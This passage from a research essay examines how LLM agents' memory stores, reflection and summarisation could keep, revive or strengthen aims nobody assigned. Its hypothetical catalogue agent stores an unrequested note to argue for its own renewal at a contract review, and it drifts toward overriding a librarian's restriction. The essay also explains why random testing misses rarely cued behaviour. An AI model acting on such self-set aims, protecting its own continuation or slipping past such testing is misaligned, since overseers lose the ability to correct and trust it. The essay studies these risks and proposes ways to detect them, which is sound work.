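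This result doesn't rule out a reading loop in systems like Generative Agents, where retrieving a memory directly changes its score. But it suggests that the catalogue agent's six entries on the nightly report matter more than its habit of rereading one of them. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a wider loop, in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes and its notes then shape its later decisions.

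### What keeps the loop in check

Rewarding memories for past use sometimes works well. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that counting how often the system had retrieved each memory could match or beat more elaborate methods in several settings. Designers have several options for keeping this benefit without letting often-retrieved memories crowd out the rest.

One approach is to enforce variety. *MEMOIR* lowers the scores of memories that resemble those already chosen and raises the scores of memories that have had little exposure, which gives a neglected restriction some chance of being retrieved again. Li and colleagues instead let only one entry from each family of copies into the agent's context. Combined with rules that excluded outdated entries and checked the final answer, this raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

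Merging removes duplicate memories before retrieval. In the system by Hao and colleagues, a model compares each proposed memory with up to five similar ones and attaches it to an existing entry if they express the same rule. The score on one set of planning tasks was 28.0 or more with this step and 23.8 without it. Merging would reduce six notes about the nightly report to one, so that aim would still be in memory.

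Feedback from results can also slow the loop. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) strengthens a memory when the user approves of the answer it produced and weakens it when the user objects. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, scores each memory by the share of its retrievals that ended in success. Although retrieval favored high-scoring memories in a simulation with 100 memories, the loop did not keep reinforcing itself over 10,000 episodes. A memory that had scored high by luck was retrieved more often, failed more often, and lost its high score. This was an easy test because the simulated world never changed.

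Expiry rules are common in commercial products, but many of them reinforce the loop. GitHub deletes any entry in Copilot Memory, the store for its coding assistant, after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever the assistant validates and uses the entry. OpenAI's 30-day rule for Codex also favors memories in use. In LangChain's deployment software, stored items expire only if the developer sets a lifespan. By default, reading an item or finding it in a search then restarts its timer. Developers can change this so that only writing an item restarts the timer, and then even an often-retrieved memory expires unless it is written again.

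### An aim for every task and an aim for one occasion

These rules favor aims that are relevant to many tasks, regardless of who set them. The assigned task benefits, because the agent consults it constantly. So does a broad stray aim such as keeping reports green. A stray aim about a single event next June or a side constraint that applies only to a few records would get little help.

Deletion is more serious for the rare-books rule than a low rank, because a low-ranked rule could still be relevant enough to return if a task about rare books came up. Suppose the curator needs six weeks to check the records and the agent has no reason to use the rule in the meantime. Under a 28-day limit, the program would delete the rule two weeks before the curator finished. If the agent reached those records during those two weeks, the store would no longer contain the instruction to wait.

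Scoring memories by task results may also fail to separate a stray aim from useful notes. Simsek simulated a nearly useless memory that the agent always retrieved together with a very useful one. Both ended with the same score, about 0.49, and a clear gap appeared only when the useful memory was retrieved alone in about 30 percent of episodes. An aim that the agent consults in every task similarly gets credit for results that come from the other notes.

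Hao and colleagues measure a memory's effect separately by rerunning the task with only that memory and then with none. Their system can retire a memory that persistently makes no difference to the task score, so it would probably remove a stray aim that has no effect on the score. But a rule against touching certain records, like the librarian's restriction, is likely to leave the score unchanged or lower it. The system could therefore retire that rule while keeping a stray aim that happened to raise the score.

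An agent could also deliberately preserve an aim by searching for the note that records it. Under LangChain's default, a single search that finds the note before it expires restarts the timer. But to search for it on purpose, the agent would need some other reminder of the aim, either in another note or in the model's weights.

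## Can an aim lie dormant until a matching cue appears?

An aim is dormant while it sits in the memory store and ordinary tasks never bring it into the context window. It isn't reinforced by use, but it stays in the store until something deletes it. If a later task closely resembles the note that records the aim, the program retrieves the note, and the aim can affect the agent's behavior again, even months later. This can happen because of how the search works, without any planning by the agent.

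### How search by meaning ranks notes

Many memory stores search with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a separate model computes from a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Generative Agents, for example, stores an embedding with each observation, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*.

To search the store, the program computes an embedding for a query and compares it with the embedding of every note. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

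cos(*q*, *n*) = (*q* · *n*) / (|*q*| |*n*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the note and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vector lengths of the two lists, so only their direction counts. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they have no similarity by this measure. The program then applies a top-*k* cut-off, returning only the *k* highest-scoring notes, where *k* might be five or ten.

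Suppose the catalogue agent once wrote "At the contract review, argue for keeping the agent", which nobody had asked it to do. To simplify the arithmetic, let each embedding have three numbers that roughly represent catalogue records, error reports and contracts.

| Note | Embedding | Task: merge duplicates (4, 2, 0) | Task: fix report errors (2, 4, 0) | Task: prepare contract review (0, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
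| Date formats | (4, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Rare books: wait for curator | (4, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Keep nightly report under fifty | (1, 4, 0) | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Argue for keeping the agent | (0, 1, 4) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

For the task of merging duplicates, the last note scores 2 / (√20 × √17), or 0.11. If *k* is 2, the program doesn't retrieve it for either everyday task but ranks it first for the contract review. In a store of several hundred notes, it could rank near the bottom all year and still come first on the day of the review.

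The query matters as much as the task. Some programs use the text of the current task as the query, while others let the agent write its own. If the agent prepared for the contract review by searching for "error counts this year", the query might look more like the one for fixing report errors, and the note about keeping the agent would rank last again.

Similarity scores reflect subject matter and wording, so a high score doesn't make a note true or useful. Li and colleagues recorded a case in which a user asked, "What was my last name before I changed it?" The top five results were all copies of a note giving the answer as "20", presumably because each copy repeated the question word for word.

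### Cues in human memory

Psychologists have found something similar in people. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson's encoding specificity principle, from 1973, holds that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". A cue helps someone remember an event only if it matches how the person took in the event.

*Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes an experiment in which participants studied pairs such as *whisky*–WATER, knowing they had to learn the word in capitals. They then saw a new word, *lake*, and wrote down six words it brought to mind. Many wrote "water". When they circled the words on their own lists that they remembered studying, they recognized only 24 percent of the studied words they had written. Given *whisky* and the other original cues, they recalled 63 percent. The effect varied greatly between words. Participants recognized some, such as QUEEN, more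 than half the time, but never recognized WATER.

An earlier study, *Associative Encoding and Retrieval* (Thomson and Tulving, 1970), compared weak cues with strong ones. Students studied lists of 24 words. For BLACK, the weak cue was *train* and the strong one was *white*. Students who had studied the words alone recalled about 11 without cues and 16 or 17 with strong cues. Other students were trained to study and recall words with weak cues, and they recalled about 18. When the researchers then switched to strong cues without warning, these students recalled only 5 or 6, no better than a similar group with no cues. The result depended on that training, since strong cues had still helped somewhat in a first experiment without it.

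Thomson had designed the experiments to prove Tulving wrong. Thomson (1984) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that colleagues first disputed the results fiercely and later called them obvious.

Embedding search only partly resembles this. A note's wording determines which queries will find it, so the same aim can have different cues depending on how the agent phrased it. But the embedding model applies the same general associations to every text, so a search for "white" would probably find a note about "black" whatever the agent was doing when it wrote the note. This is closer to the theory Thomson and Tulving argued against, in which a strong existing association works as a cue regardless of how someone learned the item.

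The best-known evidence that surroundings can also act as a cue comes from a study of divers, *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments* (Godden and Baddeley, 1975). Members of a university diving club listened to lists of 36 words, either at the water's edge near Oban in Scotland or about 20 feet underwater. Four minutes later they wrote down the words they remembered, either in the same place or in the other one.

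| Where they learned the words | Recalled on land | Recalled underwater |
|---|---|---|
| On land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

To check whether moving between places was itself distracting, Godden and Baddeley had another group learn and recall words on land with a dive in between. The dive made no difference to recall (8.7 words with it, 8.4 without).

The finding has not held up well. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, repeated the study with sixteen divers in Amsterdam and found no advantage for recalling words where the divers had learned them. Words learned underwater were easier to recall on land. Murre (2022) corrected the statistics in an addendum, which made the interaction between learning place and recall place significant, but the pattern still didn't match the original finding. The replication isn't a decisive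 refutation, because it took place in a heated pool 1.8 meters deep, with a television crew filming, and each diver did all four conditions in about an hour and a half instead of over four days. Murre accepts that surroundings affect recall in general, but puts the usual effect at around 0.25 standard deviations, which is small.

In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) found that participants recalled items better in the same surroundings where they had learned them. The surroundings were simulated scenes on Mars and underwater. The effect was larger for items that participants had judged relevant to the scene.

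In people, then, a change of surroundings usually makes a memory somewhat harder to recall, whereas a top-*k* cut-off can exclude a note completely.

### Do stored notes affect only matching tasks?

Current experiments suggest that stored notes change an agent's behavior even on tasks that don't resemble them. If dormancy worked perfectly, notes would affect only similar tasks.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In a first chat, a user made a questionable claim, such as that discarding belongings is never correct. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new session, where the agent had only the notes it had chosen to write. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent when it had not.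 When the later questions came from a different domain, a saved claim still raised the rate by about twenty percentage points.

The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap may reflect which claims they found convincing. But editing the stored note lowered the rate from 36.3 to 30.3 percent with one model in Hermes-Agent, so the notes themselves seem to have some effect.

Some programs load a note into every session, so the aim in it needs no cue and has no chance to lie dormant. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, put a short list of remembered facts into every prompt and asked five models 100 everyday questions. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" made all five more likely to leave out critical information, such as a safety warning. The share of such answers rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

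Research on memory attacks, such as *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), also finds that unwanted content saved in one session can change behavior in a later one, though the effect varies across subjects.

Evidence on delayed effects comes mostly from tasks that users assigned. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested agents on what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. At each of 80 steps in a simulated week, the agent had to continue an everyday activity and decide whether any postponed task, such as booking an appointment once a slot opened, was now due. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms, averaged 65.1 percent across eight models in the best of eight setups, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 percent.

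The agents did worse when the cue came on a later day, carrying out 44.6 percent of those tasks in the basic setup and 50.0 percent in the best one. They missed most tasks whose cue appeared only in a source they had to check, such as a portal. Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes raised success on these tasks to only 15.8 percent, and total false alarms over eight runs rose from 199 in the basic setup to 489.

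These models are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may well do better. But the agents didn't have to find their intentions in a searchable store, which would have added another way to fail. If agents miss half of the delayed tasks they are assigned, they would presumably also miss many chances to act on a dormant stray aim, or act on it at the wrong time.

Designers are trying to fix this. *ProMemAgent* (2026) has a model tag each memory with cues for when it may become relevant, and retrieves the memory when the situation matches. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) keeps a list of future objectives, each linked to the evidence for it, and separates noticing a cue from deciding whether to act. It reports better performance on delayed tasks than existing memory methods. Such systems should make agents more reliable at legitimate postponed tasks, but they would also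 make agents more reliable at recalling any stray aim stored in the same form.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a stray aim can lie dormant. Researchers could test this by storing the same harmless aim in every trial, varying only how closely the task resembles it, and recording whether the program retrieves the aim and whether the agent acts on it.

### What random testing would miss

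A dormant aim creates a problem for anyone who tests an agent by watching it work. Suppose the cue occurs in one session in a thousand. If test sessions are independent and drawn at random from the agent's normal work, the chance that at least one of a thousand contains the cue is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a cue appears in about one in 1,000 sessions, testers who run 1,000 sessions have a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that runs 100,000 sessions in normal use would encounter the cue about a hundred times.

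After meeting the cue, the agent must also retrieve the note and act on it. If it did both in half of the sessions where the cue appears, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once in a thousand tests would fall to 39 percent. These estimates assume that the note is in the store during testing, and a long-used store is hard to simulate before release.

Random sampling is the worst case for testers. A tester who suspects that contracts are a sensitive subject can write a contract task and present the cue in the first session.

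### Ways to find or remove a dormant note

Testers who can read the memory store can look for a dormant aim without waiting for its cue. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) recommends keeping memory in text files for this reason, calling it "inspectable, editable". A person could read the catalogue agent's forty notes in a few minutes and would notice the one about keeping the agent. For a larger store, another model could read every note, or a program could run thousands of unusual queries and list which notes come first. Running those queries would take far less computation than running thousands of full sessions.

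A store that records intentions explicitly is even easier to check. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026), each intention has a trigger condition, an action and a status of pending, done or canceled, so a reviewer could list everything pending. Reading the memory works less well when a note contains only a fact that suggests an aim, and it fails if the memory isn't text, as in *RPMem* (2026), which carries information between sessions as learned numbers.

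Expiry rules that delete unused notes tend to remove dormant aims, because a dormant note goes unused until its cue appears. Suppose an agent runs ten sessions a day and the program deletes any note that goes 28 days without use. If the cue appears in one session in a thousand, the note has only a 24 percent chance of meeting it in time. A store without an expiry rule lacks this protection against dormant aims, although recency decay may still lower the note's rank.

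Dates in the text can have a similar effect. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026), three models that read notes about users stopped relying on a fact once its stated end date had passed. An agent might therefore stop acting on an aim tied to "the June 2026 review" once June is over, but return to one tied to "the contract review" every year.

Embedding search is also imprecise, which makes complete dormancy less likely. Unless the program sets a minimum score, a top-*k* search returns *k* notes even when none is a good match. If the store holds forty notes and *k* is ten, every search puts a quarter of the store into the context window. The note about keeping the agent could easily appear during a task about software licenses, where a tester might notice it. These extra retrievals also give the aim more chances to influence the agent.

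### Triggers in the weights

A model can also behave differently in one rare context without a stored note. If training rewarded it for defending its own work whenever someone proposed replacing it, a contract review might trigger that disposition even if its memory store is empty. A stored note and a trained disposition could look the same from outside, since either could produce months of normal behavior and then an unrequested argument for renewal.

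The remedies differ, however. Deleting a note may be enough to remove a written aim, but reading, deleting or expiring notes does nothing about a disposition in the weights. A disposition also doesn't compete with notes for space in the context window, and every copy of the model shares it, whereas a written aim affects only agents that read the store containing it.

Emptying the store can separate the two cases only if the cue is present. On an ordinary batch of duplicate records, the agent would behave normally with or without the note, so the tester has to stage a contract review twice, once with the store and once without it. If the agent argues for renewal only when it has the store, something written there is the cause.

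## How does reflection turn episodes into standing aims?

Reflection draws a general conclusion from several of the agent's earlier notes and adds it to memory. That conclusion can include an aim that appears in none of the agent's earlier notes, and later sessions can retrieve it like any other memory.

Generative Agents made reflection well known. Park and colleagues added it because their characters generalized poorly from raw observations. One character, a student named Klaus, was asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, he chose his dorm neighbor Wolfgang, whom he saw most often but only in passing. With reflection, he chose Maria, because the model had inferred that they were both passionate about research.

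### The procedure step by step

The program in Generative Agents works as follows:

1. It adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150. This happened two or three times per game day.
2. It shows the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three "most salient high-level questions" that they can answer. One question for Klaus was "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?"
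3. It uses each question as a search query and collects the relevant memories, including earlier reflections.
4. It prompts the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. In one case, the model concluded that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification and cited records 1, 2, 8 and 15.
5. It stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the cited records.

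Because the search in step 3 can return earlier reflections, the model can build new insights on old ones. This produces a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them.

The trigger makes reflection more likely after events that the model rated highly. If every event gets a 2, the sum passes 150 after 76 events, but if every event gets an 8, it takes 19. For the catalogue agent, a morning spent on a failing nightly report could therefore trigger a reflection while the report still fills many of the last 100 records. The questions also matter, because asking what Klaus is passionate about presupposes that he is passionate about something, and the search then looks for memories that fit.

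In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold that triggers reflection in a simulated desert with 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each character had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it could edit only during reflection. In runs of 40 time steps, five characters edited their profiles when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80, and one when it was 150. There was only one run per threshold, but the trend is expected, since a lower threshold gives characters more opportunities to revise their goals.

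### From three incidents to an aim

Suppose the catalogue agent used this procedure and its store contained three records about the nightly report. They could lead to an aim in two reflections:

| Stored text | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Spent an hour on Monday getting the nightly report under fifty errors | An event |
| 2. Checked the new report on Tuesday before merging duplicates | An event |
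| 3. Put off a batch on Thursday that would have added errors | An event |
| 4. I care about a clean nightly report | Records 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5. I should keep the nightly report clean | Reflection 4 |

The description becomes an aim when "I care about a clean nightly report" turns into "I should keep the nightly report clean". The first statement interprets what the agent did, and a person could check it against the three records. It could be wrong, since the agent may have worked on the report only because the errors were holding up the move to the new database. The second is an instruction for future sessions. The records can't establish that anyone wants this, even though citing them would make the instruction look supported.

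The agent's reflection in the first example, "This library cares most about a clean nightly report", is arguably riskier. It attributes the stray aim to the library, so a later session could mistake that aim for the user's wishes.

A reflection that only describes an agent can still give it an aim, because planning turns the description into something to do. In Generative Agents, the program prompts the model to plan each day from a summary of the character's traits and recent experiences, then stores the plan in the memory stream. A character described as dedicated to his research might spend the day drafting his paper.

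Some evidence suggests that models also do this outside simulated towns. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with prompts that described only what an agent cared about and gave it no goal. In 18 percent of runs, the agent stored a goal and a later session with an ordinary prompt carried it out. The figure was 58 percent when the prompt stated the goal outright. The researchers wrote the descriptions with particular goals in mind, so 18 percent is not an estimate of how often this would happen with ordinary memories. But the result suggests that a model can turn a description of what it cares about into a plan without an explicit instruction.

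Statements of values can also affect ordinary work. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) put short value statements in a file that a coding agent read at the start of every session. On one programming-contest problem, every agent with values favoring openness to change adopted one of two newer search methods, while those with values favoring caution all kept the same older method. These statements were closer to "should" than to "care" because they included advice, such as preferring bold changes over safe ones.

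### What the 2023 experiment measured

Park and colleagues tested reflection by removing it. They ran the town for two game days with every component switched on, then interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to sudden events, and their views of other people. Some versions of the characters answered without access to certain kinds of memory. In another condition, crowd workers watched a replay of a character's life and answered in its voice.

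One hundred people then ranked the answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

| Source of the answers | Believability score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowd workers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

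With TrueSkill's default settings, the three-point gap between the full design and the version without reflections would mean that people preferred the full design about 70 percent of the time. In one example, Maria without reflection said she didn't know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, despite their many conversations. With reflection, she suggested something related to mathematical music composition, one of his interests.

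This is a good result for believability, but it provides little evidence about whether goals stay stable. The researchers did not compare the characters' goals at the end with those at the start, and a character whose goals change can still be believable. The versions without reflections also drew on memories from a town where reflection had been running throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how the characters would have developed without it.

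### What repeated consolidation distorts

Reflection is one form of consolidation, in which a model rewrites several memories as more general lessons. It can help a lot when the lessons concern methods and the agent gets feedback. In the Reflexion system, an agent writes a diagnosis of each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, this raised first-try success on a set of programming problems to 91 percent, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 without reflection.

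Reconsidering an answer without feedback may not improve it. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people and models reconsidered their first answers on three tasks. People improved on all three, but most models changed little on the two tasks with objective answers. On the subjective task, rating movies, every model got worse, by 5.1 to 29.2 percent, while people improved by 17.8 percent. What an agent cares about is also a subjective question, but it is quite different from how to rate a movie.

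The strongest evidence of distortion comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The study used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model updated a store of lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. When it then used those lessons on the same puzzles, its accuracy fell from 100 to about 54 percent.

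Starting with puzzles the model had already solved may exaggerate the drop, because some of those successes could have been lucky. A fairer comparison averaged ten runs on 33 puzzles. Accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles with consolidation, and 38.5 percent after ten passes.

The damage came from repeated updates. When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it still solved every one. Zhang and colleagues also restricted what the model could do during each update:

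| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the full records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50 to 70 percent. When old lessons are visible, an early mistake can influence every later one. Generative Agents builds its reflection trees with earlier reflections visible, which is closest to the version that scored 50 percent. The size of the effect might not carry over, because those lessons were about puzzles and not about a character.

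Part of the problem was that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. In a household simulation, lessons from one task misled the agent on a similar task that differed by a cleaning step. In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a store that combined all the tasks so far accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as one that started fresh for each task, according to an AI judge. In a shopping test, a single stored routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now", and removing it raised the success rate. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes the same risk in reflection, where the system stores a mistaken generalization that biases later retrievals.

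More capable models also declined. When four models had full control over their own memories, each improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 percent before falling to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58 to 48 percent, still above the 40 percent it scored without memory.

The same kind of error could turn a temporary target into a permanent one. Keeping the nightly report under fifty errors may have been sensible while the catalogue agent was moving records, but a lesson recorded without the words "during the move" would still apply after the move was finished. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it goal drift when biases that build up in memory gradually pull an agent away from its original instructions.

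One proposed safeguard is to require evidence for every reflection. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an agent that may call a service unreliable only if it can cite three specific failures. This would block many baseless claims, but the catalogue agent could cite three real incidents for "I care about a clean nightly report". A rule that also required evidence of a user's request would be better at catching the next step. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) adds another check, in which the model records when each lesson applies and when it does not. If the agent wrote "only until the move is finished" there, the target would at least have an end date.

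### Can reflection change an agent's values?

Besides turning a pattern of behavior into an aim, reflection might reorganize everything an agent values. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way this could happen. He defines value systematization as an agent learning to represent its existing values as special cases of "simpler and more broadly-scoped values".

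Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone may begin with many separate moral intuitions, such as that lying and cruelty are wrong, and come to see them all as consequences of a single concern for welfare. The new value is simple and gives clear answers where the old intuitions conflicted, but the person may have to give up some of those intuitions. Ngo calls this a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, where conservatism means preserving one's existing values and goals.

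The same process could make an AI's values better or worse. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would want under ideal conditions. One that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power.

In a small-scale version of this, the catalogue agent might start with the aims of merging duplicates, using consistent date formats and keeping the nightly report clean. It could combine them into a single aim, "keep the library's data orderly". The assigned work would then be one way of pursuing that broader aim, and the agent would see the librarian's rule about rare books as an obstacle because it leaves some records untidy.

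Ngo mostly had changes to a model's weights in mind. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to agents with memory and calls the process reflective goal-formation. In an ordinary chat, a model's conclusions about its goals disappear when the chat ends. An agent with persistent memory can save those conclusions and start from them next time.

The post lists several reasons an agent might reflect on its goals. Its goals may conflict, as when being helpful would mean being less honest. It may face a situation where human preferences are unclear, or it may change its mind about a basic concept such as consciousness. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

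### Means, ends and trained character

The usual objection is that an agent can reflect on how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth achieving. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives a reason to expect language agents to reflect in this way, since they store their goals as readable text and revise their plans as their beliefs change. A developer could keep the goals in a file that the agent cannot edit and limit reflection to the plans.

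Most existing systems reflect mainly on methods. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes Reflexion as diagnosing failures and proposing corrections, and ExpeL as extracting rules of thumb from successes and failures. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues also measured lessons about methods. They show that repeated consolidation can distort an agent's knowledge of how to do a task, but not that it changes the agent's aims.

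However, methods and goals are hard to separate completely. The 2026 post on continual learning argues that an agent working out how to achieve a goal will probably sometimes have to ask whether some subgoal is worth pursuing. The catalogue agent's target began as such a subgoal, and reflection could make it a standing aim without the agent ever questioning its assignment.

Another objection is that a well-trained character will survive reflection. According to the post, it is plausible that reflection would never dramatically override motivations that training had instilled deeply enough. The most relevant evidence comes from *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), in which six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs started from an empty prompt,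 and one continued for 101 versions.

Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in the prompts. In the 18 runs where the models could choose their own purpose, a search for words related to domination, deception and power-seeking found none. This supports the view that trained character is fairly robust, at least in what models write about themselves.

The experiment did not test whether behavior stayed the same, and a prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether it did. When GPT-4o tried to improve itself, it kept rewriting its prompt, but a judge could not reliably tell the resulting answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. The models also had no work history to reflect on. An agent with months of records about error counts might reach different conclusions.

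The instructions for reflection also mattered. In one run, GPT-4o was told to make itself happier, and by the tenth version of its prompt it had removed every reference to being an AI.

*MicroVerse* provides weaker support for the same view. In a separate set of nine runs, 27 of the 111 moral boundaries that characters added were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A few characters designed to be ruthless also added rules protecting others. These additions could reflect the model's trained character, but the reflection prompt displayed each character's original and current profiles together, which may have encouraged stories about moral growth. Ng and colleagues warn that an edited profile does not prove that values changed.

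There is even less direct evidence for value systematization. When Liang and colleagues let coding agents revise their own value statements, most of the statements became highly specific to the task and grew to several times their original length. In Stroganov's experiment, Grok-4 mainly extended its list of values when it tried to improve itself. One list grew from 78 to 212 words. Systematization should make values simpler and broader. Neither result fits this, but both experiments were short and recorded only text.

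The results for coding agents look more like what Ngo calls value concretization, in which values become more specific. Ngo's example is an AI that starts out valuing resources in general and ends up valuing only money, because money was the only resource in its later training. Concretization could also explain the catalogue agent's stray aim. A general aim of helping the library could narrow to keeping one number in one report below fifty, and reflection could then store that target as what the agent cares about.

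## What happens to hedges and conditions in a summary?

Agents often record an aim with limits, such as a plan to try something only if the user agrees or only until a project ends. A later summary can keep the plan but drop the limits. This omission can make the aim stronger without adding anything new, because the aim then applies to more situations.

### Five kinds of qualifier

| Qualifier | Example | What the aim becomes without it |
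|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "might" | A settled decision |
| Condition | "if the user agrees" | Something the agent can do without asking |
| Time limit | "for now" | A permanent policy |
| Scope | "in this project" | A rule for all of the agent's work |
| Source | "the agent guessed" | An aim that could have come from the user |

Recording where an aim came from is especially important for stray aims. If a note no longer records that the agent came up with an aim by itself, a later session can't distinguish that aim from an assignment.

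Suppose the catalogue agent has a tentative idea for keeping the nightly report clean, and three summaries in a row shorten it:

| Version | Text | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | My guess is that for this move we might hold back error-prone batches for now, if the librarian agrees. | |
| First rewrite | For this move, we might hold back error-prone batches if the librarian agrees. | Source, time limit |
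| Second rewrite | For this move, hold back error-prone batches. | Uncertainty, condition |
| Third rewrite | Hold back error-prone batches. | Scope |

No single rewrite looks drastic, but the last version reads as a standing plan that the librarian never agreed to. If each qualifier independently had an 80 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, all five would survive three rewrites only about 4 percent of the time. A summary could also drop the whole note, and the aim with it, so the aim gets stronger only if it outlasts its qualifiers.

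There is some reason to expect summaries to drop hedges and conditions. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a paper on storing facts outside the context window, the details that compaction discards first include exceptions to general rules and fine distinctions. Standard accuracy checks may also miss the loss. According to *FACTWASH* (2026), which proposes a test for such omissions, a factuality metric scores a summary as correct if the claim is right, even when the summary leaves out who made the claim and how sure they were.

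### Overgeneralization in summaries of research

Scientific papers are convenient for measuring this because researchers usually state how far their conclusions extend. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. It checked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: describing a whole category instead of a specific group, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

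In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

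On average, a prompt that included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with a simple request for a summary. For 100 medical abstracts, the table shows how many more summaries than originals contained a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
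| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The three Claude models were the exception, as none differed significantly from the original abstracts. Claude 2 narrowed claims slightly more often than it broadened them (13 and 10 times in 200 summaries).

Scientific summaries are only indirect evidence about aims, because a model could easily treat a finding about the world differently from an aim that guides an agent's actions. One of the three changes, turning a description into a recommendation, comes close to creating an aim because a recommendation tells someone what to do. In the four older models, this change occurred in at most 5 percent of summaries, and the reverse was about as common. The study therefore provides good evidence that models broaden claims, but little evidence that they turn descriptions into recommendations.

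### Newer models and repeated rewriting

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication with 2026 models, though it measured certainty instead of breadth. Models rewrote scientific findings as news and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 people better than the average person's did, although the people often disagreed with one another.

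Most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The results for the largest models tested were more mixed:

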